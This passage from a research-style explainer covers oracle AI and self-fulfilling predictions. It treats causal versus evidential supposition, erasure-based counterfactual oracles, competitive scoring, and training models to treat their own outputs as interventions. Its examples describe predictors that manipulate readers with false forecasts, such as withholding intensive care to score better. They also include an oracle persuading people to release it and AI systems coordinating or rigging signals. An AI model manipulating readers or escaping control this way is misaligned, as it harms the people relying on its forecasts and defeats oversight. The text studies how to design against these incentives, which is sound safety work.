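Rubi and Johannes consider two oracles that both answer no-effect queries, as when OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. Each forecast therefore depends on the other, and the pair is stable only if each is correct given the other. Rubi and Johannes argue that if a self-consistent forecast exists for an ordinary oracle, one probably exists for such a pair too. The no-effect query was supposed to leave one valid answer,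 but the pair may again have several. The same is true of a larger group, because each oracle predicts a world in which people read all the other forecasts.

A single system can cause the same problem if people ask it more than one question. LawZero's output variable is a collection of variables, one for each query, and setting one does not set the others. If a user asks about the bank twice in different words, depositors can still react to the second answer under a no-effect version of the first query. Rubi and Johannes expect people to repeat questions, because an oracle's operators would usually want to know the answers it had hidden. To exclude the Predictor's influence on the bank, a query has to cover its own answer and every related one.

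Hubinger and colleagues raise a harder case, in which there is no arrow to cut. Two AI systems trained in similar ways may give similar answers even if neither affects the other. A model that recognises this could treat its own answer as evidence of the other system's, and choose a forecast that would come true if both gave it. They conclude that ignoring the direct consequences of its own prediction probably isn't enough for a model, and that users would need to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. LawZero's safety argument doesn't settle this case either, because Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work.

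### Why the safer suppositions are harder to train for

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes, argues that a counterfactual question makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle "consequence-blind", meaning that the oracle ignores every relation between its prediction and the world when choosing what to predict. Asking about another world doesn't guarantee this. Someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight knows that both are fictional, but may still give the answer most likely to impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle asked about a town where nobody reads its forecast could still choose a figure for its effect on real depositors, because cutting an arrow in the supposed world doesn't remove that motive.

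Safety therefore depends on which counterfactual the developers choose and on how the trained system represents it. Developers can train a system to predict as though its answer were hidden by hiding some answers at random and scoring only those. But this counterfactual doesn't remove other predictors' answers. A world in which nobody can build an oracle would exclude them, but developers can't observe how any question turns out in such a world, so they can't score predictions about it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the counterfactuals they know how to implement are less safe than some that they don't.

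They do mention one possible way around this, which is to describe the counterfactual world to a generative model and hope it generalises correctly. But nobody could check its predictions against outcomes, and they warn that training might favour versions of the counterfactual world that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments. It is strongest if training produces an oracle that picks answers to serve some goal, such as a high score. Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to expect a more benign system that simply reports its estimated probabilities, since this takes less calculation than also working out which report would score best. Even for that system, the choice of supposition determines which number it reports, so a poor choice gives the user the wrong number without any manipulation.

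### Forecasts for each action the reader might take

Another way to deal with readers' reactions is to specify the reaction in the question. A central bank could ask how likely a run on a bank is if it lends that bank money, and how likely if it doesn't. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that specifying the action removes the prediction's effect on the outcome, because that effect comes through the action people take in response. In a causal graph, fixing the action blocks the path from the answer through the action to the outcome.

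But the arrow from the answer to the action remains. The reader compares the forecasts and picks an action, and only the forecast for that action can be scored. A predictor that maximises its score can therefore raise it by giving a false forecast for one action, so that the reader chooses another with a more predictable outcome.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit with a type of patient who dies 90 per cent of the time without extra care and 20 per cent of the time with it. Honest forecasts would lead the doctors to give the extra care. If the predictor instead forecasts a death rate above 90 per cent with extra care, withholding it looks better. No patient then receives the extra care, so the false forecast is never tested, and the predictor is scored only on its accurate forecast of 90 per cent without it. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to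 what actually happens, the honest pair of forecasts scores about −0.50 on average and the dishonest pair about −0.33, because death is easier to predict when its probability is 90 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem for a reader who relies on one predictor and always takes the action with the best forecast. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the reader takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. A rule that favoured good outcomes would again require someone to say which outcomes are good.

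Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the reader towards a predictable outcome, because doing so raises its competitors' scores equally. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between actions, the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium. The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

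Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models trained without the competitive score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. The simulated user's results also stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Competitive scoring avoided both problems. Hudson acknowledges that the method needs testing in more complex settings, especially with real data.

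The question also has to describe the action in enough detail. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without specifying the meal. The predictor can still influence what the diner orders, for instance by forecasting a disappointing lunch so that the diner picks something cheap. For the central bank, "lend" leaves open the amount, the terms and whether to announce the loan, and the forecast could affect each one.

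"If the central bank lends" can also be read as either conditioning or intervening. A central bank deciding whether to lend needs the interventional probability, because central banks lend mostly to banks already in trouble.

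## How do the two operations correspond to indicative and subjunctive supposition?

"If the central bank lends" doesn't show which probability the speaker wants, but English sometimes marks the difference in the verb. Philosophers often introduce the point with a pair of sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which goes back to a 1970 article by Ernest Adams. In the wording of Hájek (2014), the pair is:

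- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have.

Almost anyone who knows that Kennedy died from a gunshot will accept the "didn't" sentence. The "hadn't" sentence is much less plausible, because it requires a second gunman who was ready to shoot if Oswald failed to.

Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish indicative from subjunctive supposition by how we adjust our other beliefs. In indicative supposition, we revise our beliefs as if we had learned that the supposition is true. If we learned that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we would still believe that somebody did, so we would conclude that there was another killer. In subjunctive supposition, we hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on the thing we suppose. To suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we consider the world most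 like ours in which he didn't. He might have fired and missed, in which case Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

The same contrast arises if depositors read an alarm on Monday and a run follows on Tuesday. If nobody read the alarm, something else started the run, but if nobody had read it, there might have been no run.

The usual test for indicative conditionals, called the Ramsey test, comes from a footnote the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey suggested that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p is true, they hypothetically add p to what they know and then argue about q. He added that they are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, which makes the answer a conditional probability. The test gives the right answer for the "didn't" sentence because we know that somebody shot Kennedy. Applied to the "hadn't" sentence,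 it would wrongly imply that someone else would have shot him, so subjunctive conditionals need a different rule.

Schwarz (2018) notes in *Subjunctive conditional probability* that people use indicative suppositions to test hypotheses, by asking how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, and subjunctive suppositions to plan, explain events and assign blame. To determine whether the forecaster caused Tuesday's run, for example, investigators would have to ask what would have happened if nobody had read the alarm.

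### Joyce's account of supposition

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce treats supposing as a general operation that takes a person's probabilities and a supposition, and returns the probabilities to use under that supposition. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls such a rule a "supposition function", using the term slightly more permissively than Joyce does. Schwarz's basic requirements are that the new probabilities must obey the laws of probability and make the supposition certain. If the person was already certain of it, their probabilities should not change.

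Conditioning meets these requirements whenever the supposition has a probability above zero, and Joyce takes it as the rule for indicative supposition. Eva and colleagues point out that Thomas Bayes had already described the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens" in 1763. For subjunctive supposition, Joyce uses a causal form of imaging, which also meets the requirements.

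In these terms, evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by supposing it indicatively, and causal decision theorists by supposing it subjunctively.

In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) use causal models to explain both kinds of supposition. On their account, supposing something indicatively means treating it as if one had observed it, and supposing it subjunctively means treating it as if an intervention had brought it about. In their example, Alice supposes that the fire alarm goes off in her office, where the probability of a fire is 0.005. If she supposes this indicatively, the probability of a fire rises only to 0.032, because the alarm goes off 15 per cent of the time when there is no fire. If she supposes it subjunctively, the probability of a fire stays at 0.005. Under both suppositions, the probability that everyone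 leaves the building rises from 0.16 to 0.98, because the alarm causes the evacuation.

### Imaging on four worlds

David Lewis described imaging in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). Each possible world, or complete way things might be, starts with some probability. To image on a supposition, we leave in place the probability already on worlds where the supposition holds. We move all the probability of each other world to the world most similar to it where the supposition holds.

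Four possible worlds are enough to show how this differs from conditioning. The bank is either weak or sound, and depositors either read the forecast or don't. The probabilities come from the example of the regulator who withholds 10 per cent of forecasts for weak banks and 1 per cent for sound ones.

| World | Starting probability | Conditioning on "unread" | Imaging on "unread" |
|---|---|---|---|
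| Weak, read | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, unread | 0.020 | 0.714 | 0.200 |
| Sound, read | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, unread | 0.008 | 0.286 | 0.800 |

For the imaging column, we assume that the closest world to each "read" world is the one where the bank is in the same condition but nobody reads the forecast. The probability that the bank is weak therefore stays at 0.2, as it does under an intervention.

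Lewis regarded both conditioning and imaging as minimal changes, but in different senses. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving worlds, so the weak unread world is 2.5 times as probable as the sound one both before and after. Imaging changes that ratio but avoids moving probability to dissimilar worlds. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, also describes conditioning as a transfer, in which all the surviving worlds share the excluded worlds' probability in proportion to what they already had. In the table, that transfer moves about 0.566 of the total probability from a world with a sound bank to one with a weak bank, while imaging moves none between them.

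Imaging also gives the probability that a counterfactual is true, under Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account of counterfactuals. The sentence "if the forecast had gone unread, the bank would have been weak" is true in a world if the bank is weak in the closest world where the forecast goes unread. It is therefore true in both weak worlds, whose starting probabilities add up to 0.2. In the paper that introduced imaging, Lewis argued that conditioning has no such counterpart, because no conditional sentence can have a probability that always equals the conditional probability, except in trivial cases.

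The four worlds leave out the run, and including it raises a problem. Suppose the bank is weak, depositors read the forecast and no run happens. It is unclear whether there is a run in the closest world where nobody reads the forecast. Schwarz raises the same problem with a coin that nobody tossed. It might have landed heads or tails, and no fact about the actual world seems to settle which. Lewis's original rule still requires a single closest world. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more general version of imaging that can divide a world's probability among several others. We can then move half of the weak-bank world's probability to a world with a run and half to a world without one.

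The result of imaging depends on which worlds count as closest. Suppose someone judges similarity more by the regulator's habits than by the bank's condition. Because the regulator withholds forecasts mostly for weak banks, this person might decide that the "unread" world closest to the sound bank's "read" world is one where the bank is weak. Imaging would then give a probability of 0.992 that the bank is weak and about 0.496 that there is a run. That run probability is further from the interventional 0.14 than the 0.371 from conditioning.

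### When imaging gives the same answer as intervening

Similarity orderings for counterfactuals usually favour worlds with the same history as ours. In Lewis's approach, as Schwarz describes it, the closest worlds match the actual one until shortly before the supposed event, then diverge just enough to make it happen. Joyce suggested reusing this approach for imaging.

Pearl showed that imaging matches the do-operator under two conditions. First, worlds with the same past must count as equally similar, where "the past" means everything the supposed event doesn't affect. Second, equally close worlds must receive the transferred probability in proportion to their original probabilities. Pearl justifies giving priority to the past by counting the mechanisms that must be broken to reach a world. Keeping this week's forecast from its readers requires overriding only the process that normally delivers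 it, while a world that also has a different bank requires further changes.

The proof is short. Write z for the past, e for the supposed event and y for the outcome. Within each possible past, imaging moves a probability of P(not e, z) to the worlds where e holds, and those with outcome y receive a share of P(y | e, z). Adding the probability that these worlds already had gives

P(y | e, z) × P(not e, z) + P(y, e, z) = P(y | e, z) × P(z)

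The right-hand side is the truncated factorisation. The weak bank contributes 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.10 to the probability of a run, and the sound bank contributes 0.05 × 0.792 + 0.0004 = 0.04, for a total of 0.14.

Causal decision theorists divide the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's options. They condition on the act within each hypothesis and average the results, weighting each by its hypothesis's original probability. If the bank's condition is the hypothesis, this is the same calculation that gives 0.14. Schwarz shows that this method is also a form of generalised imaging.

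Agreement on the totals doesn't show that probability moved only between similar worlds. Gebharter and colleagues get the interventional answer without a similarity ordering, by dividing every world's probability in the same proportions. In the bank example, their rule would move 20 per cent of each world's probability to worlds with a weak bank and an unread forecast, even from worlds where the bank is sound. The total for a weak bank is still 0.2. They use causation to choose the proportions, and leave open whether a causal model could also supply a similarity ordering.

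### Suppositions that an intervention does not cover

The match holds for suppositions that set a variable to a definite value. Imaging can in principle handle any supposition, including those of the form "either this or that", which the standard do-operator cannot handle.

Pearl illustrates this with diners who had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Ten per cent of drivers take everyone to restaurant 3. The rest take eight in nine passengers to restaurant 1 and the others to restaurant 2. Overall, 80 per cent of passengers go to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent to each of the other two. Someone who learns only that a taxi didn't go to restaurant 1 should therefore consider the other two equally likely. But if the diners had ruled out restaurant 1, and each driver had otherwise kept to the same preferences,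 the diners would have had a 90 per cent chance of ending up at restaurant 2.

Imaging gives 90 per cent if the worlds specify the type of driver and 50 per cent if they don't. Pearl's structural theorist refuses to choose, because nothing in the data shows how drivers behave when a passenger rules out a restaurant. The causal model provides only a range, between the results of going to restaurant 2 and going to restaurant 3. Pearl regards the lack of a single answer as a useful warning. Joyce commented to him that defenders of imaging needn't claim a definite answer either, since there may be no fact about which "either-or" world is closest.

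"The forecast goes unread" can be an either-or supposition too, since it covers both a quiet server failure and a televised ban. If the probability of a run is 0.14 after the failure and, say, 0.4 after the ban, we can only place it between 0.14 and 0.4 under this supposition until we specify how likely each case is.

Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals* that leaving complicated "if" clauses uninterpreted is acceptable for some modelling purposes but not for a theory of what counterfactual sentences mean. People understand these clauses, and similarity accounts can at least interpret them.

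Other suppositions describe no obvious action. Pearl's example is "She would have been hired had she not been a female", which he handles by adding a fictitious equation for gender and then removing it. "The answer has no effect" is similar in the three-variable bank model, because it describes a missing arrow and not a value of C, Q̃ or Y. We had to add M, the message that depositors read, to state it as a setting of a variable.

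Some counterfactuals also involve reasoning backwards from an event to its causes, which philosophers call backtracking. Gebharter and colleagues cite the claim that a king would have been at his castle had its flag been flying. The claim makes sense because the flag indicates where the King is, even though hoisting it doesn't move him. Intervening on the flag breaks that connection and makes the claim false. A similar claim about the bank is "if the forecast had gone unread, that would have been because the bank was in trouble". Imaging can accommodate this claim with an unusual choice of closest worlds, like the one that gave a weak bank a probability of 0.992, but setting the forecast to "unread" cannot.

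### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

Several philosophers and computer scientists have used causal models to say when counterfactuals are true. On their account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the model after an intervention that brings about A. *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs 2012) compares the resulting logic with Lewis's and extends it to more complex sentences. According to *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, Briggs found that a natural extension to counterfactuals with another counterfactual as their consequent invalidates modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B".

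A simplified bank example shows how modus ponens can fail for nested counterfactuals. Suppose the forecaster issues an alarm exactly when the bank is weak, and depositors run exactly when they read an alarm. This week the bank is weak, so there is an alarm and a run. To evaluate the sentence "if there had been an alarm, then if the bank had been sound, there would have been a run", we first set the alarm, which disconnects it from the bank's condition, and then make the bank sound. The alarm stays on and the run still happens, so the sentence is true. There was in fact an alarm, so modus ponens would let us conclude that there would have been a run if the bank had been sound. That conclusion is false, because the forecaster would have issued no alarm for a sound bank, and depositors would not have run.

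Setting the alarm to the value it already had changed no facts about the week, but it changed the causal model in which we evaluated the rest of the sentence. On a similarity account, the actual world is always among the closest worlds where a true supposition holds, so supposing something true can't make this difference. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* therefore explores giving up the similarity interpretation for causal-model counterfactuals. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, replies to Briggs's counterexample but also presents his own counterexamples to theories that rely strictly on interventions. Intervening and imaging can therefore differ once suppositions are nested, but this doesn't affect the bank's 0.14, which involves only one supposition.

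### How well does the pairing hold up?

Eva and colleagues tested the pairing by comparing each probability rule with an established theory of how to change yes-or-no beliefs. They used AGM revision (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson) for indicative supposition and KM update (Katsuno and Mendelzon) for subjunctive supposition. To turn probabilities into beliefs, they assumed that a person believes any proposition whose probability is at or above some threshold.

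They found conditions under which conditioning satisfies every AGM principle and conditions under which imaging satisfies every KM principle. For conditioning, the threshold must lie between 0.5 and about 0.618, and the resulting beliefs must be consistent and include everything that follows from them. They found no similar conditions for conditioning with KM update or for imaging with AGM revision.

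The principle that most clearly separates imaging from AGM revision is Preservation, which requires us to keep all our beliefs if the supposition is compatible with them. Imaging can violate it, as a counterexample adapted to the bank case shows. Suppose we know that no run happened, and think there is an even chance that depositors read a reassuring forecast. Suppose also that if they did read it, the forecast prevented a run. Conditioning on "nobody read it" leaves the probability of a run at zero, because we know there wasn't one. Imaging on it raises the probability to 0.5, because there is a 0.5 chance that the forecast prevented one. The subjunctive supposition therefore requires us to give up our belief that no run happened, which the indicative one lets us keep.

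These results support the link between the probability rules and the theories of belief change, but they don't show that the mood of an English verb reliably indicates the right rule. Eva and colleagues explicitly set aside cases where grammar and meaning don't match. The sentence about the King's flag, for example, has a subjunctive verb but concerns evidence. The opposite mismatch also occurs. The linguist Stefan Kaufmann argued that people sometimes assess indicative conditionals by working out the answer for each background possibility and averaging, without first asking what the "if" clause reveals about the background. Schwarz suggests that this averaging may really give a subjunctive conditional probability. Someone who did this with "if the forecast goes unread, there will be a run" would answer 0.14 despite the indicative verb.

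Another objection is that generalised imaging permits too much. Gebharter and colleagues show that, with suitable transfers of probability, it can reproduce ordinary conditioning, so the rule by itself doesn't guarantee that a supposition leaves the past unchanged. In the blog post *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, Schwarz calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". Generalised imaging becomes a definite rule for subjunctive supposition only when something else, such as a causal model, determines the transfers.

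Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, challenges the contrast between the two operations. He includes all the chance factors in his description of each world, so each world has a single closest counterpart after an intervention and Lewis's original imaging is enough. He proves that imaging on an event gives the same probabilities as conditioning on a stronger statement, namely that everything is as it would be if an intervention had brought the event about. Glymour and Meek made a similar point about decisions. Huber's proof requires positive probabilities even for worlds that break the model's normal equations, which the usual approach leaves out. If he is right, both kinds of supposition can be treated as conditioning, and they differ only in the statement conditioned on.

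### Supposing that an answer goes unread

If a predictor supposes in the indicative that its answer goes unread, it has to consider why nobody read it. The regulator may have seen a bad inspection report, and this possibility raises the probability of a run to 0.371. In Hubinger and colleagues' more extreme case, people ignore the predictor because a deceptive AI has taken over. Under the subjunctive supposition, the predictor doesn't have to consider why, so its estimate of the bank's condition stays the same and the probability of a run is 0.14.

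According to Schwarz, the two suppositions give the same probability if and only if learning that the supposition is true wouldn't change the subjunctive estimate. A depositor who learns that this week's forecast went unread should raise that estimate from 0.14 to 0.371, so the two probabilities differ here. If the forecast were withheld at random, the estimate would stay at 0.14.

The gap can be larger after the event. Suppose depositors read an alarm and a run followed, with the probabilities from the earlier alarm example. If we suppose indicatively that nobody read the alarm after all, we still know that the run happened, so its probability stays at 1 and we look for another cause. To find the probability that the run would have happened anyway, assume that an alarm never prevents a run and that everything else about the depositors stays the same:

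- P(weak | alarm and run) = 0.144 / 0.16 = 0.9
- P(run anyway | weak, alarm and run) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- P(run anyway | sound, alarm and run) = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25
- P(run anyway | alarm and run) = 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.59

So the alarm was responsible for the run with a probability of about 0.41, which the indicative supposition can't tell us.

Before a forecast comes out, the verb does little to distinguish the two suppositions. "If nobody reads this forecast" is grammatically indicative, but a person who says it may want either number. Stating why nobody reads it is safer. Gebharter and colleagues do the same in the office example. If a friend tells Alice that the fire alarm went off, she should think a fire more likely, but if the friend adds that a malfunction set it off, she shouldn't. Likewise, a user who wants 0.14 can ask about a week in which a server fault unrelated to the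 bank prevents anyone from reading the forecast.

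## How can a predictor be trained to treat its own output either way?

Describing a server fault in the question helps only if the predictor has learned to treat such a fault as its user intends. Hubinger and colleagues explain that ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A model that learns from historical records never influenced the events in them, so training doesn't reward it for accounting for its own influence. Training doesn't reward it for ignoring its influence either, because the records contain no case in which its prediction should have changed an outcome and didn't. The records probably include forecasts by people and earlier models, as well as people's reasoning about the effects of forecasts. How the model treats its own answers depends on how it generalises from such material.

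Developers can try two training methods. One is to hide some of the predictor's answers at random and score only the hidden ones, which trains it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. The other is to train it to treat its own answer as an intervention, so that it accounts for the answer's effects without using the answer as evidence about earlier facts.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

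Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, call their design the counterfactual oracle. They assume the worst about the system: it wants to escape its confinement, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Each question then goes as follows:

1. The user asks about something measurable, such as whether a bank will suffer a run, and the oracle gives a number.
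2. With some small probability, an erasure occurs.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing. Either nobody reads it, or the oracle has already received its zero by the time somebody does.

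The reward also determines which answer is best. Let o be the oracle's answer and r the probability of a run in a week when the answer is erased. If the oracle's penalty is its squared distance from the outcome, its expected penalty in an erased week is

r(1 − o)² + (1 − r)o² = r(1 − r) + (r − o)²

Nobody reads o in an erased week, so o can't change r. The oracle can reduce only the last term, which is zero when o equals r. Weeks with a published answer add nothing to the total, and the erasure rate only multiplies it, so the best answer is r whenever that rate is above zero. If r is 0.14, the expected penalty in an erased week is about 0.120 for an answer of 0.14 and about 0.153 for an answer of 0.32. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the same result for every proper scoring rule, which is a rule whose expected score is highest when the answer is the true expected value.

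Since r is the probability of a run given an erasure, the reward trains the oracle to condition on the erasure. If the regulator chose which forecasts to erase, the same reward would train it to report 0.371. It learns to report 0.14 only if the erasures are independent of the bank's condition and of anything else that influences runs, because conditioning and intervening then give the same probability.

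Erasure must also be independent of the answer. Suppose the operators erase answers below 0.2 twice as often as other answers. A squared-error score is never positive and a published answer scores zero, so the oracle would do better by avoiding erasure. If the correct answer is 0.14, answering 0.2 would carry about half the average penalty of answering 0.14.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the correct answer under this training is 6, and publishing it raises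 the actual profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network received only a company's number and couldn't reason about its readers, so the experiment confirms what the reward trains a network to predict but provides little evidence about how a more capable system would behave.

### What erasure costs

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, developers get one scored answer for every hundred questions. To estimate the 0.14 from outcomes alone, with a standard error of 0.03, they would need about 134 erased weeks. That takes about 13,400 questions, or more than 250 years of weekly forecasts for one bank, so they would have to pool many banks or rely on what the predictor has already learned. Raising the rate to 50 per cent would supply the same data in about five years, but users would lose half their answers. Armstrong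 and O'Rourke allow several questions in one erasure event, with the scores added together, which produces more scored answers per event but hides more answers from users.

The outcome has to be measurable even though nobody has read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must still test the treatment after the answer is erased. Operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because people's reactions to its answer would influence the outcome used to score the first oracle.

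Despite these drawbacks, real erasures give developers actual examples of the situation they ask about. In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that any probability could appear valid if a hypothetical scenario contradicts the training data outright. Real erasures avoid this problem because the data include weeks in which nobody read the answer.

### Erasure as a message

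The researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the counterfactual oracle needed a reward function, or whether a simple sequence predictor, which predicts the next observation from a series of earlier ones, would be enough. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a sequence predictor would be enough. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the history. The system always gives its best prediction of what would follow if e came next, whether or not the operators erase that prediction.

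Armstrong requires that after e, the probability of the next observation not depend on what the system predicted. This removes the loop between prediction and outcome, but it doesn't guarantee the interventional answer. In the regulator's case, nobody reads a withheld forecast, so its content can't affect the run, and Armstrong's condition holds. A predictor trained on the regulator's record would still answer 0.371 after e, because e would be evidence of a weak bank. To get 0.14, the operators must also choose at random when to erase.

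Operators can also use the message e to compare two predictions, one made with e in the history and one without it. Armstrong suggests this comparison as a measure of how manipulative a prediction could be, since a large difference means that publishing the prediction would account for much of the forecast outcome.

### Asking about a random number instead

Hubinger and colleagues propose a random-number method that they describe as closely related to the counterfactual oracle. The user makes the erasure part of the query by conditioning on a random number that people have agreed to treat as a signal to ignore the predictor. This doesn't require a set of erased and scored answers, because the model uses its general knowledge to predict what would happen.

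But the user can't make the model believe the number was random, because a language model conditions on observations, such as a display that shows the number, and has to infer what produced them. The less likely the number was to come up by chance, the more likely rigging seems. Suppose the model initially gives a one-in-a-million chance that a hidden AI rigged the generator to show exactly this number. If the number would otherwise come up one time in ten, seeing it raises the probability of rigging to about 1 in 100,000. If it would otherwise come up one time in a million, the probability rises to about 1 in 2.

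A common number would therefore be safer, but people would have to ignore the predictor more often, which brings back the drawback of erasure. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about simulations and influence through other predictors, and they are generally pessimistic about any query that conditions on people ignoring the output.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

Erasure keeps the predictor's answer from reaching its readers. The other training method lets the answer reach them but stops the predictor from treating its own answer as evidence about the world.

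*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what goes wrong without such training. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. The expert chose each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it chose, when the true probability is a half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It happens because the location of the prize guided the expert's choice but not the model's.

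In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating on the action are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning and intervening differ by the factor P(a | θ), which describes how an informed expert would choose. An intervention deletes this factor, just as the truncated factorisation deletes the factor for how a forecast normally comes to be unread. The model can still learn about θ from what happens after its action, but not from the fact that it took that action.

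Another of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert starts by choosing machine 3 at random and loses. If it conditions on its choice, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33 despite the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

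Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each kind of update. The conditioning model kept repeating its earlier choices and settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. The intervening model tried more machines at first, and in the last five rounds of every run it chose the best one almost every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the direction of the difference follows from the formulas.

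The same mistake can affect a forecaster. Suppose a predictor learned from analysts who had seen banks' private books, then issued an alarm without seeing them. If it later treated that alarm as an analyst's, it would raise the probability of a weak bank from 0.2 to 0.69 without any new evidence. Language models can make this mistake because their own earlier words enter the context in the same form as a user's. Ortega and colleagues add that retraining a model on data that includes its own text will only confirm its delusions. The error is small when the other observations already reveal the hidden fact.

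### Factual and counterfactual error signals

To train a model out of self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues use different error signals for the model's observations and its actions. At the start of each training episode, the trainers draw a hidden fact at random and show it to an expert but not to the model.

In factual teaching, when an observation is due, the model assigns probabilities to the possible observations, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually appears.

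When an action is due, the model assigns probabilities to what the expert would do and samples an action from them. This sampled action, not the expert's, goes into the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done in that situation. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the trainers then discard that action. This is counterfactual teaching, because the model is scored on an action that nobody took.

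The method works because the model picked its actions without seeing the hidden fact, so they carry no information about it. In 1,000 episodes with the two boxes, the model might open box 1 about 500 times and find the prize in about 250 of them, so predicting a prize with probability 0.5 gives the lowest loss. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that, after training, a model flexible enough to represent the best solution treats past observations as evidence and its own past actions as interventions.

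Erasure relies on a similar property of the data. The trainers make the erasures independent of the bank, just as they make the model's actions independent of the hidden fact in the other case. Both systems can then learn from the data by ordinary training, and neither needs an explicit definition of the do-operator.

Counterfactual teaching requires the model to learn a symbol and its intervened version as two separate things. With two possible values per step, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 once each step can be either observed or set. The method also needs an expert who can respond during training. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, because they don't show what would have happened after a choice that differs from the recorded one. A different recording that begins with the model's choice may come from an episode with a different hidden fact. More data wouldn't remove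 this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left unsolved in 2021.

### LawZero's do-queries and toy cases

LawZero builds on this work. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require (in requirement 3.28) that training teach the Predictor to answer queries of the form Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)). To answer one, the Predictor estimates how likely y is, given x, if the system releases q as its answer to some question about a in context b. Under the same requirement, no learning signal may pass back through the released answer into the Predictor.

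Remark 3.29, which follows the requirement, suggests two sources of training data. One is statements in do-notation, generated for example from small samples of a causal graph. A developer could use the truncated factorisation to calculate the probability of a run under do(alarm) in the bank model, then train the Predictor to output that probability. The other is toy cases of performative prediction, which developers create to add the results to the dataset. For example, they might show forecasts to volunteers playing depositors in a game and record who withdraws.

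The ban on a returning signal is easiest to see in the arithmetic of training. A network learns by small adjustments that reduce its error. Let r(o) be the probability of a run if the system publishes the forecast o, and let r′ be the rate at which that probability rises with o. The slope of the expected squared error is

2(o − r) + r′(1 − 2o)

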